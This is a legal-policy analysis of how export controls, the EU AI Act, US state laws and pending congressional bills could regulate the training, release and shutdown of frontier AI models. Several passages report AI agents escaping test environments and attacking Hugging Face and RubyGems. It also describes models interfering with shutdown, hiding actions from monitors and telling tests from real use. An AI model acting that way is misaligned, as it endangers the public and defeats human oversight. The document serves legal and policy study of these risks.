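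A voluntary review needs little legal authority, because any company may show its product to the government. The 28 messages suggest that officials went beyond review and were helping to decide which customers could have a model first.

### Licensing in disguise?

The Cato Institute calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that seldom agrees with Cato about regulation, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Kessler's answer to a congressman is good evidence for both views. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the executive order's process.

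OpenAI's experience also supports the charge. On the day Lutnick exempted the trusted partners, OpenAI said it was releasing its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Gao reports that officials approved access one customer at a time. OpenAI called this a short-term step. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best product, so it would have found the request hard to refuse.

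The administration says the review is voluntary and presents the order against Fable 5 as a last resort against one dangerous weakness. A developer that skips the review breaks no law. Frazier, who had earlier called for a similar review period, described section 3 as "conspicuously hands-off." Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch, and the framework did not yet exist, which weakens Cato's claim that Fable 5 shows what happens to companies that avoid the tests. The case shows that a developer can cooperate and still lose its model, which should worry companies at least as much as the risk of avoiding the tests.

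Cato goes further and argues that the arrangement is worse than formal, FDA-style drug approval. The FDA has to apply known standards and give reasons, and companies can appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over an unpublished standard. This is a fair complaint for a company trying to plan a release. But FDA approval would be a far heavier burden overall, since it can take years and drug companies can't opt out, while a developer that thinks Commerce is bluffing can still release its model.

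The charge is therefore about half right. The executive order does not create a licence, but Commerce's letter to Anthropic gives companies a strong reason to treat the review as compulsory. The threat in that letter depends on the doubtful claim that using a hosted model is an export. Like the FDA's letters about cloning, the threat has worked without being tested in court.

A developer might also be able to prove that officials sent a future letter to retaliate against it for criticising the government, which would give it a constitutional claim that does not depend on what counts as an export. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked that designation and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against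 Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She did not rule on the export order.

### The earlier duty to report training

Days before it labelled Anthropic a risk, the Defense Department had considered using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology. Congress passed the act during the Korean War to give the President power over industry for national defence. President Biden had used it in 2023 to impose a duty on developers while they were still training their models, which no product-safety agency has done.

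In Executive Order 14110, Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or intended to. The companies had to report on their training, how they protected it, who held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. They had to do this even if they never sold or released the model and had no foreign customers. But the reporting duty only gave the government information. If a company reported that its half-trained model could design a pathogen, the duty gave officials no power to stop the training run.

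The main legal basis was section 705 of the Act, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." Critics objected that the Act is about increasing production, not restricting it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), finds this objection weak because section 705 covers information and does not require the government to order any production. It gives more weight to the fact that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, which made a continuing peacetime duty to report unusual. Nobody had sued over the reporting duty when LawAI wrote the memorandum. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

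LawAI surveyed the powers that the government might use to license frontier models without a new statute. It concluded that existing powers could not support a full licensing system, though some could support part of one. It expected the First Amendment to be the main legal obstacle to controlling models through export law. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Weights may have less protection than source code, because people cannot read them. Anthropic had never published Fable 5, and the dispute over it was mostly about what counts as a release.

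The most aggressive option in the memorandum uses another part of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In theory, the government could control training directly by giving scarce AI chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or by ordering the others to put different work ahead of training. But no President has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and LawAI thought this use unlikely. After the tariff ruling, a court would also ask whether Congress meant a law for directing wartime supplies to let the President decide which AI models companies may build.

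The same Act also allows companies, with the President's approval, to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits for carrying them out. LawAI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to share safety research, pause training or limit how fast their training runs grow. The government could also write safety conditions on both training and release into its contracts with AI companies. Courts are fairly lenient about contract conditions, but a developer could escape them by giving up its government business.

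## The EU AI Act as product-safety law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explicitly brings general-purpose AI models under product-safety law, so a regulator does not have to argue that a model is an article or a drug. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market and fine the developer. Its power over training is much weaker, and lawyers disagree about where that power begins.

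### Fitting general-purpose models into product law

Most EU product laws follow the same pattern. The legislature sets safety requirements for a type of product, such as toys or lifts. The manufacturer checks that its product meets them, sometimes with the help of an outside body, and puts a CE mark on it. It may then sell the product in every member state. The rules apply when a product is "placed on the market", which means supplied in the EU for the first time, whether for money or free.

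The Commission followed this pattern when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and set strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose, which is also why most chatbots fall outside the FDA's device rules. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the bill was still being negotiated, and the European Parliament and the member states added a separate chapter on general-purpose models before passing it.

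Like product law, that chapter applies when a developer offers a model in the EU, so a developer in California that does so has the same duties as one in Paris. But the chapter omits many of product law's other requirements. A model needs no CE mark or certification by an outside laboratory. The developer of an advanced model must evaluate it and assess its risks before release, but does not need the Commission's approval to release it.

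The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the chapter covers. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under Article 53, the developer of such a model must:

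- keep technical documentation, including a description of how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence can avoid the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

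### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act defines models with systemic risk mainly by their "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this total includes operations used for pre-training, generating synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before deployment.

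A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word). Roughly two go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

A total of 9 × 10^24 operations is just below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would reach 10^25 in about 29 days.

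The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. A developer that has planned a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations should therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, possibly before the run begins. This is one of the few rules in any product-safety law that applies to a model before it exists. But the notice need contain little more than the estimate and the method behind it, and the Commission cannot respond by forbidding the run.

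A developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the computing power used to train it. The developer must still comply while the Commission considers the argument, and it cannot rely on its safeguards to avoid the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its size and training data, and can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

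### Duties and powers

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This is a much wider range of harms than the CPSC can consider.

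The Commission can request documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model. It can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk the evaluation revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act describes these measures as requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

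Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, about a hundred times the basic cap on the CPSC's civil penalties. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted in the same article, expects corrective orders to be more common than large fines in the first year, and thinks that having to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

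None of these powers expressly lets the Commission halt a training run. If a model is already on the market, the Commission could demand a change that requires retraining, but the orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern its availability to customers.

### How far the Act reaches training

Two provisions appear to put training outside the Act. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

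Other provisions make little sense unless the Act covers some training. The duty to notify can arise before training ends, and Article 55 requires developers to address risks that come from a model's development as well as its use. The Act's preamble calls for safety measures throughout a model's lifecycle, and the Commission considers that lifecycle to begin when the large pre-training run starts. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of that run until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

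A court could reconcile most of these provisions by separating the duty from its enforcement. A developer that never places a model on the market is not its "provider" and has no duties. Once a developer releases a model in Europe, the Commission can ask how it managed the risks during training. By then it is too late to carry out any missing assessments, so a developer that plans to sell in Europe has to comply from the start. This reading probably would not satisfy everyone, because the Commission could not act on most failures until after release.

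The Commission's guidelines also extend the Act further into training by treating everything a developer builds from one pre-training run as the same model. Developers can release several versions from a single run, improving each through more reinforcement learning. Once the first version is on the European market, the exclusion for development before a model is placed on the market should not apply to work on later versions. On this reading, the Act covers a good deal of reinforcement learning with live tools, though not a new pre-training run. However, the guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

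Internal deployment raises a similar problem. In the guidelines, the Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own model to decide on loans would be covered. A model that only helps its developer's researchers run experiments probably would not be, although the Commission might call it essential if the company could not produce its chatbot without it. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market. A company does not ordinarily supply a model to itself, so this definition makes it harder to argue that internal use places a model on the market.

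The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, goes further than the text of the Act. Developers can use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Those who follow its safety and security chapter set points during development at which they will evaluate a model, for example after it has used a certain amount of computing power. They also agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, they should send the AI Office a first report within five days.

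Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The promise to stop development is the closest the European system comes to a way of halting training, but each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing the Code also cannot give the Commission powers that the Act does not grant, just as Altman's public statements could not give a Florida judge power over OpenAI's training.

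| Situation | Do the Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply? |
|---|---|
| Planning a run above 10^25 operations for a model to be sold in the EU | The developer must notify the Commission |
| Pre-training that model | Yes, according to the Commission, but the exclusion for development points the other way |
| Further training of a model already on the EU market | Yes, if the Commission is right that it remains the same model |
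| Internal use that is essential to a service or affects people's rights in the EU | Yes, according to the Commission |
| Other purely internal use | Probably not |
| A new model that escapes during testing | Disputed |
| A model that the developer keeps off the EU market entirely | No |

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's break-ins before telling the public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

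The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because his firm represents developers in dealings with the office. The office sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

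Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave more detail on 9 October, when the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the questions about security included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. This question concerns testing and training, though the Commission's power to act on the answers may be limited.

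On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent them requests. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

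Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, disagreed. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. They want new liability rules to fill the gap, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

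Scannell's is the stronger argument if the escaped model was entirely new. The Act's duties begin when a model is supplied, and nobody has supplied this one to anyone, although its escape may harm the European market. The Commission could cite the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. Even without the exclusion, the duties would still fall on someone who has placed the model on the market.

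The Commission would have a stronger case if the agents ran on a version of a model that was already on sale in Europe. It could then rely on its broad definition of a single model, without needing the comparison with a virus. European judges also interpret legislation in light of its purpose, as the Law Lords did with the embryo statute, so they may be more receptive to this argument than American judges.

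The Commission has already taken the position that some duties apply during testing. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a report that the Act required about an incident in May. In that incident, models escaped from a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

By mid-October, the Commission had not announced any finding that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law over the break-ins. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and Benifei thinks it needs far more support. The office can also struggle to use its powers. After the American export order, the EU took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, according to The New Indian Express.

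### Is systemic risk a product risk?

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk from a model's high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market. The effect may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

Large-scale manipulation looks unlike the danger from a faulty heater, which either overheats or does not, and which its manufacturer can fix. Manipulation depends on how many people use a model and what they want from it, so inspecting one copy may reveal nothing wrong. Product law also relies on technical standards, and nobody yet knows how to write a reliable one for loss of control. A critic could conclude that the EU is trying to govern powerful companies with a form of law designed for goods.

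But European product law has always covered more than defects that injure the buyer. The EU limits emissions from every new car because the exhaust from millions of cars makes people ill, even though the exhaust from one car does little measurable harm to anyone. The Act also ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, which its developer controls more than anyone else does. This reply is convincing when the danger comes from a released model, such as one that helps many criminals write malicious code.

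The reply is weaker for a model that escapes from its developer's own computers. No customer has received the model, so it is hard to see how the harm would spread through a value chain. The legislature could have defined the risk more broadly, but it would then have had to show that the EU had the power to regulate that broader risk.

### The limit in Article 114

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws to make the internal market work properly, so that goods and services can move freely between member states. The AI Act is based mainly on this article, as are the July amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

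The Court of Justice explained the limits of the power in *Germany v Parliament and Council*, known as the Tobacco Advertising judgment. In 1998 the EU had banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, arguing that differences between national advertising laws obstructed trade and distorted competition. Germany replied that the ban was really a health measure, and the treaty did not allow the EU to harmonise national health laws as such.

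In October 2000, a few months after the FDA lost its tobacco case in the US Supreme Court, the Court of Justice annulled the directive. It held that the internal-market power covers only measures that genuinely aim to improve how the market works, not market regulation in general. Such measures must remove appreciable distortions of competition, or obstacles to trade that exist or are likely to arise. A ban on advertising in magazines might have passed this test, because magazines cross borders. But the directive also banned advertising on posters and on café ashtrays and parasols, which did nothing to help trade. The Court accepted that protecting health could be a decisive factor in a measure that met the test.

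The Act's rules for released models should survive a similar challenge. Without them, member states would probably have adopted different safety rules, and a developer would have had to change its model or its paperwork for each country. The EU is allowed to set a high level of safety when it adopts common rules in place of national ones.

A European licence to train models would be harder to defend, especially for models that a company never intended to release. Such a model does not cross a border as a product, so licensing it seems to do little for trade between member states, which was the Court of Justice's objection in 2000 to an EU ban on tobacco advertising on ashtrays. Still, the Court has allowed the EU to regulate production. In 1991 it held that the internal-market power was the right basis for rules on waste from factories making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, because different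 national rules gave some factories lower costs than others. In 2002 it upheld a ban on manufacturing high-tar cigarettes in the EU, even for export, because smugglers might bring them back.

The EU could use the first decision to argue that uneven national rules on training distort competition between AI developers. It could use the second to argue that a model kept inside a company might leak or escape into the market. Both arguments are plausible, but the EU would need evidence that the distortion was appreciable or the leaks likely. Even a valid licence would not cover most frontier training, which takes place in the United States. The EU's main leverage over that training is the developers' wish to sell to Europeans.

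## American laws and bills that name frontier models

A regulator that relies on a law about toys or medicines has to argue over what the law covers, when it applies, which harms count and what orders the regulator may issue. A legislature can settle these questions in advance by writing a law about frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, which rely on disclosure, reporting and audits and do not require official approval before release. Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would let federal officials shut a model down, and one expressly covers development.

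### The three state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Because each developer writes its own plan, one with a lax plan may still comply with the law. These larger developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

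New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, and the state's attorney general enforces them. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as the bill's main distinguishing feature.

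California's SB 1047 would have applied at an earlier stage. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. By September it had six sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan, 2026). The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover an equally dangerous model built with less computing power.

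Every developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on each new model by the time of its release. It would also have to tell Commerce about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Loss of control counts as such an incident even if nobody is hurt, and the reporting form must show whether the incident involved internal use. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify.

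Companies that had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and pay an outsider to check every year that they were following it. They would need a current disclosure statement on file to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. This requirement resembles a licence to train, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a developer because its model is dangerous.

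The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the company's plan is good enough, in addition to the annual audit of whether the company follows it. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe would count heavily under this standard, although it might not be "likely" enough for the FTC. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

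The verifier would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems. The bill would penalise a developer for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access or failing to file reports. It does not clearly penalise ignoring the verifier's advice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

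In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. This is an advantage, but the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules. It would also require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's warnings. However, the bill shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one of their strongest reasons to be strict.

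### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act goes further than any of the laws discussed so far. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violations would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

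A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an unsupervised attack or crime, help with a weapon, or a model that evades human control. A break-in that did modest damage would not meet this test by itself, though it might be evidence that something worse could happen.

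These words give Commerce clear authority, so the major questions doctrine would be of little use to a developer. A developer might have a better argument about a model still in training. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and is "made available or used" in commerce, so a developer halfway through pre-training could argue that no frontier model existed yet. The Law Lords faced a similar problem with the words "where fertilisation is complete." Commerce could reply that the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training of" such a model, and that a power over development would achieve little if it began only when development was finished. Commerce would probably win, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding "or is being trained."

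The bill also leaves unclear how close the danger must be before officials can act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk, and a risk can be present today even if the harm would come in two years. On that reading, Commerce could act well before a catastrophe was imminent, though Fathom's criticism assumes it could not. A developer would answer that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless.

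The Secretary could immediately issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning the developer if there was no time. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, but no court could review the order until the Secretary had made it final. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making new findings.

These limits improve on the export-control letter to Anthropic, which gave no reasons. The Secretary would have to explain a final order in writing, publish it with any necessary redactions, and send every order, provisional or final, to Congress within three days. But Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks. A provisional order that short could end without becoming final, and the developer might never get a court to review it. The bill preserves constitutional challenges to section 8 itself and to the Secretary's authority,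 but it does not clearly let a company immediately claim that officials used a valid power to punish it for criticising them, as Judge Lin found the Defense Department had done to Anthropic.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop the FTC or CPSC from using an older law for that purpose. It might not have stopped the letter to Anthropic, since Commerce could say its purpose was to keep technology from foreign military intelligence.

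### The shutdown bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. It would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take such steps after a "covered incident." These incidents include a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage.

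Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk response to the Hugging Face attack, but the sponsor's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced what its system had done.

The bill might not cover that attack. It applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the system escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Even then, the bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means one model, a new model would be exempt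 at first, when its developer knows least about it.

The bill also does not mention training. Its list of possible orders is not exhaustive, but all the examples concern a model that is already running. Homeland Security might be able to stop reinforcement learning with live tools, in which the model runs as it learns, but would struggle to stop pre-training.

| Question | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
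|---|---|---|---|
| What thing? | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if available or used in commerce | A system whose computing cost more than $100 million |
| What act? | Release, with some duties for internal use | Development, internal use or release | An incident outside testing |
| Which harms? | Mass casualties or very large property damage | The same | Deaths, economic damage, loss of control or interference with oversight |
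| What order? | Penalties for breaking the law | Suspension of development, internal use or release | Restrictions or a shutdown |

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials would be more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to stop a cyberattack with it. The bill would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident, so the department might learn of an attack as short as the one on Hugging Face with little time left to help. The power would be more useful afterwards, if a company wanted to restart a system before fixing the problem.

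### After the November elections

Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new members take their seats in January, and any bill the old Congress has not passed by then expires and has to be reintroduced.

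Lieu wants the shutdown bill passed before then. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reports. The FRONTIER Act was before the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

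Both bills could return next year with better prospects, but President Trump could veto them. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for safety rules on frontier models but describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain.

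### Who can displace state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill also bars states from enforcing such obligations, which would weaken any argument that "new" protects laws already in force. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the legislation would federalise those laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) gives a similar reading of the earlier June draft. That draft would have displaced state law for three years, but the July bill has no expiry date.

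The bill would not override general state laws, so California could still sue OpenAI for nuisance or unfair business practices. But OpenAI might object to a court order to let outside experts inspect its sandboxes, because the order would impose an audit duty. That objection would be stronger against Florida's request for third-party approval of new models.

Industry groups want one national rule because complying with fifty is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that displacing state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act would displace only a few of them and so save much less. Its single 72-hour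 deadline for reporting incidents would still be simpler than a different deadline in every state.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum and let states go further. A state law requiring incident reports within 24 hours would clearly be more protective than the federal minimum, but it would be harder to tell whether a law with a different auditing method was more protective. By late November Trahan had not published the bill's text, and it was unclear who would decide such questions.

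The Trump administration has tried to displace state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, but neither measure cancels a state law.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" if it conflicted with federal regulation. Federal law can displace a state law without expressly mentioning it, for example when a company cannot obey both. The executive order had suggested that such a conflict could arise if a state law required a developer to alter a model's truthful answers, because the developer might then deceive its users and violate the FTC Act. This could happen in an unusual case, but it hardly affects the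 frontier-model laws, because a company can publish a safety plan or report a break-in without making its model give false answers.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is slightly overstated, since a valid FTC rule can displace a conflicting state law, but a policy statement is not a binding rule. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to an FDA statement that the agency's approval of drug labels blocked lawsuits under state law. The FDA had put the statement in the introduction to a rule without first inviting the states to comment. The FTC did invite comments, but a court would still decide for itself whether the laws conflicted. Colorado replaced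 its AI Act in May, before a court ruled on two lawsuits challenging it.

Federal political pressure can help stop a state bill without preemption. In February the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that HB 286, a frontier-model bill, was "unfixable." The bill had passed a House committee without opposition but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

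### An FDA for AI

None of these laws or bills would require a developer to get government approval before release, as a drug company must. The closest is a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, though the model would not have to pass. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the senators see the tests' coverage of extreme scenarios as a strength.

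An approval law needs a defined product. A manufacturer cannot freely change a drug after the FDA has approved it, but developers update AI models often, and another company may fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools. The AI Now Institute adds that if the law covered every company that developed AI for its own use, Walmart would count as an AI company. A computing threshold avoids this problem but may miss smaller models that people use in dangerous settings. An approval law would also have to define which changes require a new application, a task that the FRONTIER Act leaves to the Commerce Department for the Act's own reporting rules.

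Approval also needs a test that predicts harm. If a test has *n* independent runs and none fails, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure therefore suggests a risk below one in 1,000. A developer could run a model three million times without a failure and reach a limit of one in a million. AI tests can be much larger than drug trials, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and some models can distinguish tests from real use.

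In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell emphasise that nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms people fear, and that the harms can spread in a way that a drug's side effects usually do not. They conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier models poorly, but they think better testing and experience with milder rules could make approval more workable. This is a good argument for starting with audits and incident reports, which would show regulators what goes wrong, though it is a weaker argument for delaying approval requirements if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

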